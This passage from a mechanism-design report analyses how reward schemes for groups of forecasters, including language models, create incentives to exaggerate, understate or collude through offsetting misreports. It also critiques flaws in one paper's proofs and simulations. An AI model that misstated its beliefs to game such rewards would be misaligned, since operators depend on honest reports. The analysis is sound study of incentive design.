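If five forecasters start from even odds and each sees an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, a forecaster whose signal points to the event gives it a probability of 0.7. That forecaster expects any other forecaster's signal to agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the others report honestly, m is 0.532 and the formula gives 1.37. If the others report only 0 or 1, m is 0.58 and the formula gives 1.18. Both results exceed 1, so the best available report is 1 in either case, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports 0 or 1.

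The group's expected Brier score falls from 0.183 with honest reports to 0.132 in this equilibrium. Combining the five signals perfectly would give 0.121. But an individual report's expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. If one of the five had a much better signal, right 95% of the time, all five would still report 0 or 1. A user who saw a single report of 1 couldn't tell whether the belief behind it was 0.7 or 0.95.

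The limits of the scale affect the group forecast too. If the five original forecasters could report any number, they would choose 1.11 and −0.11, and the group's expected score would improve slightly, to 0.128. Widening the scale beyond those two values would have no effect. *Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) studies the choice of limits for committees whose members report strategically. When members' information follows a uniform distribution and the designer picks the best limits, deciding by the average report does better than deciding by the median, however many members there are.

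### Forecasters who hold to different beliefs

The outlook for the group is worse if forecasters don't share a prior. Two language models with different training might still disagree about a question after seeing each other's probabilities. Each model's target for the average would then be its own belief, so the forecasters would no longer be working towards the same goal.

Li and colleagues' main result applies here. When players know each other's targets and all the targets differ, at most one player can report anything other than the lowest or highest value allowed. Suppose five forecasters hold firmly to beliefs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6, whereas honest reports would average 0.7. The forecaster who believes 0.6 thinks the event is more likely than not, yet it reports 0 because the three reports of 1 already bring the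 average to its target of 0.6.

Players who know only the distribution of the others' targets do much the same. If targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and five players have equal weight, those with targets below 0.4 report 0 and those with targets above 0.6 report 1. So 80% of possible targets lead to a report of 0 or 1, and with ten players 90% would.

*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) explains how such a contest escalates. In its model, each member of a group knows one part of the truth exactly and has a known bias, a preference for a group average above or below the truth. In a group of n, each report has 1/n of the weight, so a member shifts its report by n times its bias. It then shifts further to offset the exaggeration it expects from the others. The others do the same, so without limits on the reports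 the process would never end. With limits, every member, with at most one exception, will sometimes want to report a value beyond them.

Rausser and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Grüner and Kiel, in which members exaggerate but have no reason to counteract each other. In every equilibrium of that model, each member expects the group's decision to match its own ideal, given what it knows. The same is true in the Gaussian example, where a forecaster who sees s and reports 0.833s expects the average to be 0.5s, which is its own best estimate.

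A similar contest arose in finance over LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark calculated from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs, leaving out the highest and lowest. Banks stood to gain financially from moving the benchmark away from the truth, and charges of manipulation led to huge settlements. Forecasters on a leave-one-out reward, by contrast, gain only by moving the average towards what they believe, but a plain average still gives them a reason to misreport.

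### Feedback rewards favour the ends of the scale

The leave-one-out reward does contain some protection against exaggeration. If a forecaster reports r and the others average A, its reward equals

(2/n)(r − A)(y − A) − (r − A)²/n².

The first term rewards the forecaster for pulling the average towards the outcome, and it grows in proportion to the distance between r and A. The second term is a penalty proportional to the square of that distance, so it eventually makes further exaggeration unprofitable. But the penalty is multiplied by 1/n² and the first term by 2/n, so the penalty shrinks relative to the first term as the group grows. With 100 forecasters and m = 0.5, the forecaster's best report is 0 or 1 unless its belief is between 0.495 and 0.505.

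The feedback reward of Wang and colleagues, a person's opinion multiplied by the group's error, has no such penalty for distance from the others. To see what it does to a report, put opinions and outcomes on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), so that a belief p corresponds to an expected outcome of P = 2p − 1. Let x be the forecaster's stated opinion and M the average it expects from the others. If the group forecast is the plain average, the expected feedback reward is

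x × (P − (n − 1)M/n − x/n).

Only the last term, x/n, the forecaster's own effect on the group's error, can keep its report from being extreme. When one report barely moves the group forecast, this term is almost zero and the reward is close to x(P − M), which is linear in x. The best opinion to report is then 1 if the forecaster's belief is above the expected group forecast and −1 if it is below. A belief barely above the expected group forecast therefore leads to the same report as near-certainty.

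For example, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.6 while the others average 0.5, so that P = 0.2 and M = 0. In a group of five, its best opinion is 0.5, or a probability of 0.75. This is less extreme than the 1.0 that would be best under the leave-one-out reward, because the forecaster's own effect on the error is large in a small group. In a group of ten or more, its best opinion is 1, or a probability of 1.0.

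Li and colleagues find an even stronger effect in a version of their game where a player's loss is linear in the group's average. Whatever the others do, a player can do no better than make the most extreme report in the direction of its target. Under the feedback reward, the direction still depends on what the forecaster expects the rest of the group to report.

Once the simulated group in Wang and colleagues' model predicts perfectly, its members earn zero whether their opinions are mild or extreme. The group stays accurate as long as the average weights its members give to the signals are in the right proportion. The reward therefore determines the group's prediction but not how strongly each member states its opinion.

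### Competitions and votes

Exaggeration can also improve a group's forecast when nobody is trying to improve it. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) analyses a contest with a prize for the forecaster whose estimate of an uncertain quantity is closest to the truth. Each forecaster sees one shared signal and one private signal. In equilibrium, they exaggerate their private information, and their average forecast is more accurate than it would have been if they had all reported honestly. When the private signals are strongly correlated, the forecasters randomize their reports, but they still exaggerate and the average still improves.

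Forecasters probably exaggerate here for a different reason than under a leave-one-out reward. A forecaster who stays close to the shared signal has many rivals nearby and seldom comes closest, so there is an advantage in standing apart. Exaggeration still improves the average for the same reason as in the Gaussian example. Each honest forecast gives weight to what everyone already knows, and averaging keeps all that weight while diluting each private signal. In that example, any common multiple between 0.5s and about 1.17s gives a better average than honest reports do. Exaggeration for an unrelated reason can easily fall within that range, whereas the equilibrium under the leave-one-out reward is exactly the best multiple, 0.833s.

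Voting is an older example of how people who share a goal can still do better by misreporting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, show that it need not be an equilibrium for everyone to vote "sincerely", each for the option that looks better on their own information, even when all the voters want the group to choose the better option. As Rausser and colleagues explain, a vote affects the result only when it is decisive. A rational voter should therefore consider what a decisive vote would imply about the others' information.

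Suppose three people vote by majority on whether an event will happen, starting from even odds. Each has a private signal that says "yes" 90% of the time if the event is going to happen and 40% of the time if it isn't. Someone with a "yes" signal gives the event a probability of 0.69, so their sincere vote is yes. But if the others vote sincerely, this vote matters only when one of them has a "yes" signal and the other a "no" signal. Two "yes" signals and one "no" signal give a probability of only 0.46, because a "no" signal is rare when the event is going to happen. The voter should therefore vote no. If one person always votes no while the other two stay sincere, the group's accuracy rises from 81% to 82.5%.

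These voters can misreport which option they favour, but a yes-or-no ballot gives them no way to exaggerate. Their incentive to misreport still comes from the rule that combines their votes. With these signals, the group should predict the event only when all three signals point to yes, so a majority rule with sincere votes predicts it too often. If the group required a unanimous yes, sincere voting would be right 83% of the time and no voter could improve on it.

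## When is the truth the best report?

Under a plain average, forecasters can earn more by exaggerating because honest reports average to the wrong number. A better way of combining reports might therefore make honesty the best strategy. There is also a general argument that contribution rewards favour honesty: a forecaster can earn more only by improving the group forecast, and the natural way to do that is to report what it believes. A well-known family of auctions is based on this reasoning, and in those auctions honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do.

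### How the argument works in auctions

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses one outcome for a group of people who value the options differently. Each person states what every possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total stated value. It then charges each person for the loss they cause the others, which is the highest total value the others could have had without that person minus the total value the others get from the chosen outcome.

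Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) gives an example with two items and three bidders. Bidder 1 values either item, or both together, at 2, and bidder 2 values either or both at 1. Bidder 3 values a single item at 1 but the pair at 4. The mechanism gives both items to bidder 3, for a total value of 4. Without bidder 3, the other two could have taken one item each, for a total value of 2 + 1 = 3, so bidder 3 pays 3 and gains 1. That gain equals the total value with bidder 3 minus the total value without them, which has the same form as a leave-one-out reward.

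To see why honesty is best, write v(x) for what outcome x is really worth to a bidder, b(x) for what the bidder says it is worth, and B(x) for the total value the others state. After the payment, the bidder's gain is

v(x) + B(x) − a constant,

where the constant depends only on the others' statements. The mechanism picks the x that maximizes b(x) + B(x). If the bidder is honest, b and v are the same, so the mechanism maximizes exactly what the bidder wants. It makes no difference whether the others are honest. If bidder 1 falsely claimed to value an item at 5, bidder 3 would have to pay 6 for a pair worth 4, and would be right to let it go.

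The proof assumes that the mechanism searches for the best outcome given what people report, and that an outcome's value to one bidder doesn't depend on what the other bidders know. A group of forecasters may meet neither condition. A plain average is a fixed formula that doesn't search for the forecast with the best expected score. The other forecasters' reports are also evidence about the event, so they can change what a forecaster believes.

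### A VCG mechanism for probabilities

York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) designed a VCG mechanism that works with a weighted average in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*. A lender asks members of a community how likely each applicant is to repay a loan, then lends to the applicants with the highest average probabilities, provided those averages are above a threshold.

Suppose there is one applicant, two recommenders with equal weight, and a threshold of 0.7. If the loan goes ahead, the first recommender pays 0.7 minus half of the other's report, and receives 0.5 if the borrower repays. If the first recommender believes that the chance of repayment is 0.7 and the other reports r, the loan is worth

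0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5r − 0.7 = 0.5r − 0.35

to the first recommender. This is positive when r is above 0.7, which is also when an honest report of 0.7 leads to a loan. Honesty is therefore a best choice whatever the other recommender reports.

The payment includes the other recommender's stated probability, as a VCG payment includes the other bidders' stated values. A leave-one-out reward has no such term because it depends only on how well the group forecast matches the outcome.

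The design still treats each belief as fixed, like a bidder's taste. But if the two recommenders start from even odds and have independent evidence, the first would become more confident on learning that the other was optimistic. With a belief of 0.7, it would want the loan to go ahead whenever the other reports more than about 0.613, because at that point its updated belief is 0.787 and the average of 0.787 and 0.613 is 0.7. To get that result, it should report 0.787 instead of 0.7. So even a genuine VCG mechanism can reward exaggeration when forecasters can learn from each other.

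### A proof that assumes its conclusion

Zhaohui Wang uses the name VCG for the leave-one-out reward itself. In Wang's model, the group averages its reports and predicts the event if the average is above a threshold. The reward depends on how bad the resulting mistakes are. To prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, Wang notes that a forecaster can't affect the subtracted term, then asserts that the best group result "requires truthful reports". Nothing supports that step here, although in an auction it follows from the mechanism's search for the best outcome.

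The paper's own settings provide a counterexample. The penalty is 10 for a missed event and 1 for a false alarm, so it is worth predicting any event with a probability above 1/11. But in the main simulation, the group predicts an event only if the average forecast is above 0.3. Suppose five forecasters have the same information and all believe the probability is 0.2. If they all report 0.2, the group predicts "no", with an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2. If one of them reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to 0.36, the group predicts "yes", and the expected loss falls to 0.8. That forecaster gets an expected reward of 1.2 for exaggerating, but would have got nothing for reporting honestly.

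Wang's other main theorem, on accuracy rewards, holds that forecasters rewarded by the Brier score will understate the chance of a rare event if their beliefs are correlated. The proof assumes that each belief is calibrated, meaning that events believed to be 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It also assumes that the true probability, given everyone's beliefs, is the plain average of those beliefs.

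These assumptions conflict unless all the forecasters always agree. If forecaster 1 has belief p₁, calibration implies that the chance of the event is p₁. The averaging assumption implies that it is the average of p₁ and the belief that forecaster 1 expects forecaster 2 to have. Both can be true only if that expected belief is also p₁, and the same must hold with the forecasters swapped. In the proof about plain averages, this condition forced all beliefs to be identical. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state the general result that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one of them has nonzero weight.

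The derivation also contains an algebra mistake. If a forecaster lowers all its reports by δ, its expected score changes by

−δ² + 2δ × (average belief − frequency of the event).

Under the paper's assumptions, the bracketed term is zero, so the best shift is also zero. The paper gets a different answer because it replaces the frequency of the event with twice the average product of belief and outcome.

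### What the simulations and classifiers test

Wang's simulations divide the share of events the group misses when forecasters pursue their rewards by the share it misses when they are honest. A ratio of 1 means pursuing rewards does no harm by this measure. In the main simulation, five forecasters have beliefs with a correlation of 0.5, and 30% of events happen. The Brier reward raises the share of missed events from 2.8% to 20.3%, a ratio of 7.25. The contribution reward has a ratio of 1.00, but that figure comes from assuming that forecasters are honest, as the theorem predicts.

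An appendix drops that assumption and has forecasters choose their best replies over 20 rounds. The table shows the ratios, including those for a third reward, which forecasters get for being close to the others' average.

| Simulation with five forecasters | Contribution reward | Brier reward | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent beliefs | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Correlation 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
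| Correlation 0.5 | 8.9 | 19.2 | 1.0 |
| Correlation 0.95 | 6.7 | 27.9 | 1.0 |
| Correlation 0.5, others' reports hidden (separate simulation) | 100 or more | 32.0 | 1.0 |

Wang says the ratios for the contribution reward are high because forecasters had not had time to settle on honesty. But if honesty is a dominant strategy, it is a best reply to whatever the others report, so forecasters who choose best replies should be honest from the first round, apart from ties and sampling errors. The simulated behaviour is therefore evidence against the theorem. In a separate check, forecasters could gain by misreporting in 10 of 100 trials under the contribution reward and in none under the Brier reward. Wang attributes those 10 cases to sampling error.

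The Brier results are hard to interpret too. The average shift in the main simulation is −0.375, but the average belief is only 0.3 and a probability can't go below zero. In another simulation with the same group size and correlation, the shift is about 0.06.

A low ratio doesn't show that reports are honest either. If everyone copies the group average, the average stays the same, so the agreement reward can have a ratio of 1.0 even if no report is honest. In another test of the contribution reward, forecasters who couldn't see each other's reports moved theirs by up to 0.485, yet the group missed no events. The paper suggests that the deviations happened to cancel out. A simpler explanation is that the costs led the group to predict "yes" nearly every time, which can also result in no misses.

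The paper's experiments with real data test contribution as a way of setting weights, not whether rewarding contribution keeps reports honest. Five classifiers, each trained on a different 60% of the available features, looked for network attacks or credit card fraud, and the system gave more weight to those that had contributed more. The classifiers received no reward for their contribution and could not change their reports in response to one.

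Weighting classifiers by their contribution did about as well as simpler methods. On one set of network data, contribution weights missed 0.9% of attacks and a majority vote missed 1.1%. On credit card fraud, the majority vote was better, missing 15.4% compared with 16.2%. On real network traffic with seven types of attack, the best single classifier had an average recall of 75% on the rare types, compared with 56% for contribution weights. The weights were more useful against sabotage. When half of ten classifiers reversed their predictions, the weighted group missed 1.6% of attacks, while a median missed 49%.

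One experiment combined four ordinary classifiers with four versions of the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro, each with a different prompt. The version that reasoned step by step was the second least accurate of the eight but received the largest weight, 0.40. Compared with the unweighted group, weighting by contribution reduced missed attacks from 38.6% to 29.6% but raised false alarms from 5.2% to 13.1%. The experiment doesn't show how a model would report if its reward depended on its contribution.

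### A rule that makes honesty an equilibrium

A weaker form of the VCG argument works for forecasts if the operator combines reports correctly. Let q* be the probability of the event given everything the forecasters collectively know. If the operator's rule produces exactly q* whenever all the reports are honest, then honesty is an equilibrium under the leave-one-out reward.

The proof assumes that all forecasters but one are honest. If the remaining forecaster could see all of the others' information, it would give the event some probability q*. Because the score is strictly proper, its expected score would be best if the group forecast were q*. An honest report makes the group forecast q*, and any other report either leaves it there or moves it to a number with a worse expected score. An honest report therefore does at least as well as any other, whatever the others know, so it also does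 at least as well on average when the forecaster can't see their information.

Two forecasters with independent evidence provide a simple case. Suppose the event starts at even odds and each forecaster has a signal that is right 70% of the time. The signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once it is settled whether the event happens, one signal says nothing more about the other. If both signals point to the event, each forecaster believes 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3. Starting from even odds, independent evidence combines by multiplying the odds:

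(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or a probability of 49/58 ≈ 0.845.

The plain average would be 0.7, as if the second signal added nothing. For other starting probabilities, the rule divides the product by the starting odds once for every forecaster after the first, so that those odds count only once.

A forecaster that believes 0.7 expects the other forecaster to agree with probability 0.58. If it reports 0.7, the group forecast will be 0.845 when the other agrees and 0.5 when it doesn't, which are the correct probabilities, and the group's expected Brier score is 0.181. If it exaggerates to 0.9, the group forecast will be 0.955 when the other agrees and 0.794 when it doesn't, and the expected score worsens to 0.224. If the group forecast were a plain average, its best report would be 0.868.

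In *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, Conitzer proves a version of this result in which participants report their information instead of a probability. The operator calculates the probability from all the information and pays each participant the leave-one-out reward. Each participant then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others know, as long as the others also report honestly.

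Asking for information avoids a problem that no rule for combining probabilities can solve. Suppose one person sees the result of one fair coin toss, another sees the result of a second, and the event is that the two match. Each puts the probability of a match at 0.5 whatever they see, so nobody can learn the answer from their honest probabilities, although together they know it. But Conitzer's operator needs to know in advance how every possible piece of information bears on the event. Conitzer acknowledges that this is impractical and suggests having some participants report facts in ordinary language and others turn those facts into probabilities.

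### Shared goals and offsetting lies

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, gives a more general version of this reasoning for voters who have different information but want the same result. If they vote in the way that is best for the group, nobody can gain by changing their vote, because any gain for one would be a gain for all. So whenever sincere voting would lead to good decisions, some equilibrium leads to decisions that are at least as good.

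Forecasters given a leave-one-out reward share a goal in the same way. If the operator's rule turns honest reports into q*, the group can't do better by reporting any other way, so honesty is an equilibrium. Plain averages lack this property, and Austen-Smith and Banks showed that majority votes can lack it too.

McLennan's argument doesn't rule out other equilibria, including ones in which the forecasters misreport their beliefs. Suppose the forecaster that believes 0.7 triples its odds, from 7/3 to 7, and reports 0.875. If the other forecaster also believes 0.7, it can divide its odds by three, to 7/9, and report 0.4375. The product of their odds is still 49/9, so the group forecast is still 0.845. If the first always triples its odds and the second always divides its odds by three, the group forecast is correct for every combination of beliefs, and neither can gain by changing. In this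 example, the second forecaster reports a probability below one half even though it believes 0.7.

This example also shows why honesty isn't a dominant strategy even under the correct rule. If one forecaster always triples its odds, the other does best to divide its own by three, because an honest report would leave the group forecast too high.

These offsetting lies also earn the forecasters more than honesty does. When both are honest, the expected Brier score is 0.210 for either forecaster alone and 0.181 for the group, so each earns 0.029. When both distort their reports, the group's score stays at 0.181, but the score for either alone worsens to 0.260. The operator compares the group forecast with this worse score, so each forecaster's reward rises to 0.079, almost three times as much for the same group forecast. Auctions have a similar weakness. Brown University lists gains from colluding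 on false bids among the known problems of VCG.

If the reward uses the logarithmic score, the only equilibria other than honesty are offsetting shifts of this kind. When each probability is written as its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the rule adds the reports instead of multiplying them. The group's expected loss is then a convex function of the reporting rules, as it was for the Brier score under a plain average, so every equilibrium must give the best possible group forecast. Only q* does that, so the reported log-odds must always add up to the total from honest reports. If every combination of beliefs can occur, this requires each forecaster to add a fixed amount to its log-odds, with these amounts summing to zero.

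So a forecaster's reports could still rise and fall with its beliefs while being consistently too high or too low. Forecasters that began honest would have no individual incentive to start misreporting in this way. But if models' errors already cancel out, training that rewards only the accuracy of the group forecast also gives them no incentive to correct those errors.

### When forecasters have read the same evidence

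Multiplying odds is correct only for independent evidence. Suppose that both forecasters have read the same article and nothing else, and each puts the probability at 0.7 because of it. The correct group forecast is 0.7, but multiplying their odds counts the article twice and gives 0.845. If one forecaster reports 0.7, the other does best to report 0.5, which keeps the group forecast at 0.7. They could also each report about 0.604, which would give the same group forecast.

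The forecasters now *understate* their beliefs, whereas under a plain average they would exaggerate them. In both cases they are correcting for the operator, who underestimates how much separate evidence they have when using the average and overestimates it here. Honesty is the best strategy only if the operator knows how much of the forecasters' information is shared, which can change from one question to the next.

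Forecasts can be highly correlated even when the forecasters' mistakes are independent, so a high correlation doesn't show that they share much information. The classifiers in Wang's experiments had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but on one of the network datasets they were right about 99% of the time. Classifiers that accurate would have a correlation of about 0.96 even if their mistakes were independent, because they would nearly always agree on the right answer. An operator needs to know whether forecasters tend to make the same mistakes, and for rare events that can take many resolved questions to find out.

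### When only the decision counts

If the group forecast is used only to make a yes-or-no decision, many reports can lead to the same reward. In the lending example, with two recommenders and a threshold of 0.7, a report below 0.4 always blocks the loan, even if the other recommender reports 1. A recommender who believes 0.2 therefore gets no reward whether it reports 0, 0.2 or 0.39.

York and colleagues find that for honesty to be the only best choice under their mechanism, the forecaster must be uncertain enough about the others' reports that any misreport could change the decision. With a single threshold, this is guaranteed if the others could hold any beliefs and every recommender's weight is below both the threshold and one minus the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, every weight must be below 0.3, so the lender needs at least four recommenders. If the lender has no threshold and picks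 the best few applicants, a recommender can add 0.1 to every probability without changing the ranking or its reward.

The same thing happens under the correct rule for combining odds. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed event, so the group should predict the event only if its probability is above 0.8. If the two forecasters have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, the group should predict the event only when both signals point to it. A forecaster who believes 0.7 can report anything between about 0.64 and 0.90 and the group will make the right decision whichever signal the other has, so the honest report is a best choice, but 0.9 is equally good.

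A plain average would give the forecaster a reason to exaggerate in this situation. Two honest reports of 0.7 average to 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so the group would wrongly predict "no". If one forecaster reported 0.95 instead, the average would rise to 0.825 when the other honestly reports 0.7, but would stay below 0.8 when the other reports 0.3.

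## Does Shapley attribution make forecasters honest?

When the group forecast is a plain average, the leave-one-out reward encourages forecasters to exaggerate and gives nothing to forecasters who duplicate each other. The Shapley reward averages a forecaster's marginal contribution over every order in which the group could assemble. It does reward forecasters who duplicate each other, and it reduces the exaggeration without removing it, but it can also give forecasters a reason to enter more than once.

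### How the Shapley reward divides a gain

Write v(C) for the score of the forecast that the operator would make from the reports of group C alone. With n forecasters, the Shapley reward of forecaster i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every group C that doesn't include i, and |C| is the number of members in C. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i.

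Suppose three forecasters report 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the event happens. The operator averages the reports, uses 0.5 when there are no forecasters, and scores the resulting forecast as one minus its Brier score. The forecaster who reports 0.7 arrives first in two of the six possible orders of arrival, raising the score from 0.75 to 0.91, a gain of 0.16. It arrives second in two orders, adding 0.09 when it follows the forecaster at 0.5 and 0.0375 when it follows the forecaster at 0.6. It arrives last in the other two and adds 0.0425. Its average contribution across the six orders is 0.08875.

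The same calculation gives 0.0325 to the forecaster at 0.6 and −0.03125 to the one at 0.5. The three rewards add up to 0.09, the group's full improvement in score from 0.75 to 0.84. The leave-one-out rewards would be 0.0425, 0 and −0.0375, which add up to only 0.005.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division with four properties. The rewards add up to the whole gain (*efficiency*). Two members who would add the same amount to every group earn the same (*symmetry*). A member who never adds anything earns nothing. If two games are added together, each member's rewards from them also add, so an operator can calculate rewards question by question and sum them.

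### Fair shares of what forecasters report

These four properties make the division fair in a particular sense, but none of them depends on whether the reports are honest. If the forecaster that reported 0.7 believed 0.6, it would still earn 0.08875 when the event happens, and the division would still have all four properties. An honest report of 0.6 would have earned it about 0.043.

Designers of markets for data and models often use Shapley values for their fairness and deal with honesty separately, if at all. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) design a market in which companies buy data to improve their predictions. They prove that buyers do best by bidding what better accuracy is worth to them, but the proof doesn't cover sellers. They assume that sellers can't change the quality of their data, so sellers' only strategic choice is how many copies to sell.

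Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, study a setting closer to a group of AI forecasters. Participants keep their models private and share only predictions, which a host combines using weights that can differ from question to question. The value of a group is the total weight its members receive, so each participant's Shapley value is its own average weight. The paper's guarantees cover fair rewards and the benefits of taking part, but not whether participants submit what their models really predict.

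### The best report under a plain average

The effect of Shapley attribution on honesty follows from its formula. The derivation below is new to this report, but it uses the same steps as the one for the leave-one-out reward.

Suppose a forecaster believes p and expects each of the others to report m on average. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to every group size, so the forecaster wants to minimize the sum of the expected Brier scores of groups that include it, with one term for each size k from 1 to n. If it reports r, the expected forecast of a group of k is (r + (k − 1)m)/k. Raising r slightly changes that group's expected loss at the rate

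(2/k) × [(r + (k − 1)m)/k − p] = 2(r − m)/k² − 2(p − m)/k.

Write H₁ for the sum of 1/k and H₂ for the sum of 1/k², both from k = 1 to n. Adding up the rates for all group sizes and setting the total to zero gives (r − m)H₂ = (p − m)H₁, so the best report is

r* = m + (p − m)H₁/H₂.

For five forecasters, H₁ is 2.283 and H₂ is 1.464, so the multiplier H₁/H₂ is 1.56, compared with 5 under the leave-one-out reward. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and expects the others to report 0.5 maximizes their expected reward by reporting about 0.656, rather than 1.0 under the leave-one-out reward. With m = 0.5, the best report stays strictly between 0 and 1 for beliefs between about 0.18 and 0.82, a much wider range than under that reward. The multiplier grows slowly with group size, to 1.89 for ten forecasters and 3.17 for a hundred.

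The exaggeration is milder because the Shapley reward includes the case where the forecaster arrives first. The group forecast is then just its own report, so honesty is best. As the group grows, the forecaster has more reason to exaggerate, but each report has less effect on the group forecast. The best report is therefore a weighted average of the best reports for each group size k, with weights proportional to 1/k². With five forecasters, arriving first has 68% of the weight and arriving last only 3%.

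With two or more forecasters, the multiplier is above 1, so honesty is best only if p = m. The leave-one-out reward has the same condition. So unless some beliefs are exactly 0 or 1, honesty is again an equilibrium only among forecasters who always agree.

When forecasters exaggerate less, they also correct less for the weakness of the plain average. The table compares honest reports with the equilibrium under each reward, using the earlier example of five forecasters with independent signals that are each right 70% of the time.

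| | Report of a forecaster who believes 0.7 | Expected Brier score of the group | Expected Brier score of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.70 | 0.183 | 0.210 |
| Shapley reward | 0.79 | 0.162 | 0.217 |
| Leave-one-out reward | 1.00 | 0.132 | 0.300 |

Under the Shapley reward, forecasters' individual reports stay close to their beliefs, but the group forecast improves less. The forecasters still share the goal of maximizing a weighted sum of the average scores of groups of every size, with weight 1/k on groups of k. With five forecasters, single reports have 44% of the total weight and the full group has 9%.

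The Shapley reward can also make learning more stable. In the earlier example with an unlimited scale, five forecasters who all updated at once under the leave-one-out reward swung further from the equilibrium with each update. Under the Shapley reward, they would go from reporting 0.5 times their signal to 0.64, then 0.60, and settle near 0.61.

### Why contribution payments can't guarantee honesty

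A theorem by Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, shows that for a large class of payments, a different formula for contribution cannot remove the remaining exaggeration. In their setting, each participant stakes money, reports a forecast, and receives a payment once the outcome is known.

The theorem applies to payments that are truthful in the strong sense, meaning that honesty is the only best report whatever the others report, and that also satisfy *normality*. Normality means that if a change of report raises one participant's expected payment, it can't raise anyone else's. Any such payment must be *additively separable*, meaning it is a score for the participant's own report minus a separate score for each of the others' reports.

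For a yes-or-no event, the main step of the proof is short. Consider the payment to any one participant, and the reports r_i and r_j of two participants. By truthfulness, i's honest report gives i its highest expected payment, and by normality it gives everyone else their lowest. In both cases, a tiny change in r_i around i's belief has no first-order effect on the expected payment, whatever j reports. So the interaction between the two reports must also have an expected value of zero. Call the interaction X₁ if the event happens and X₀ if it doesn't. Then

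r_i X₁ + (1 − r_i)X₀ = 0.

The same argument for j gives r_j X₁ + (1 − r_j)X₀ = 0. If the two reports differ, both equations can hold only if X₁ and X₀ are zero, so the payment contains no interaction between the reports.

Contribution payments contain such interactions. For example, the squared error of the average of two reports includes the term r₁r₂/2. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* uses the theorem to explain why its market pays for accuracy instead of contribution. If payments must also add up to a fixed budget and treat all participants alike, the only remaining option is the safe design described earlier, which pays each participant based on their own score minus the average score of the others.

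The paper concludes that a contribution reward must give up at least one of these properties. But its theorem uses only truthfulness and normality, so relaxing the budget or treating participants differently wouldn't be enough. The Shapley reward with a plain average is neither truthful nor normal. Suppose an event has probability 0.6 and two forecasters report 0.2 and 0.6. If the second exaggerates to 0.68, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The second forecaster's expected reward rises by 0.004, so its honest report was not its best one. The first forecaster's expected reward also rises, by 0.0104, which violates normality.

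The theorem also assumes that participants care only about their average payment, stakes are fixed in advance, there are finitely many outcomes, and payments vary smoothly with reports. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) describes the participants as people whose beliefs don't change in response to what others do. Forecasters with different evidence about the same event may not fit that description.

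Giving up normality makes other truthful payments possible. One design from the 2008 paper scores half of the participants with a rule that depends on the other half's reports. If those reports cluster in a narrow range, the rule can make scores differ more within that range, where accuracy matters most. The design is truthful if the participants treat the other half's reports as fixed. But if those reports carry information about the outcome, the design can have the problem that Witkowski and colleagues found when other forecasters' reports multiply a score.

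### Honesty when the others are honest

An operator can instead settle for a truthful equilibrium. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that Shapley rewards have one when organizations such as hospitals pool data to train a shared model. A mediator holds back a validation set that no contributor has seen. The value of a group's data is the log probability that a model trained on it assigns to the validation set, minus the log probability that a model without any data assigns. In forecasting terms, this is the improvement in the logarithmic score.

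The proof requires everyone to agree on a Bayesian model, including the starting probabilities and how each contributor's data relate to what the model is learning. The validation set must come from the process the model describes, and each contributor must believe that the others' submissions do too. That belief is correct if the others are honest and the model is right. Each contributor may submit only one dataset.

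These conditions ensure that honest data from any possible group lead to the correct prediction for that group. A dishonest submission can then only worsen the expected score of any group that includes it. This result is similar to the earlier one for the leave-one-out reward, but it requires more, because the operator's rule must be correct for every subgroup as well as for the full group. For forecasts of future events, the outcome can serve as the hidden validation set, but knowing how to combine the reports of every subgroup is much harder.

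When the operator does have the correct rule, the Shapley reward has an advantage over the leave-one-out reward. In the earlier example of offsetting lies, two forecasters raised their leave-one-out rewards without changing the group forecast. Shapley rewards always add up to the improvement in the group forecast, so each forecaster would earn about 0.034 whether both lied or both were honest. Sim and colleagues use the same property to argue that no equilibrium can give contributors a higher total reward than honesty.

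The lies would not be an equilibrium, because the Shapley reward also depends on how each report scores by itself. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the evidence is independent, the score is logarithmic and the rule for combining odds is correct. The forecasters' shared goal is then a convex problem whose solution requires every group's forecast to be correct, including the forecasts of groups of one.

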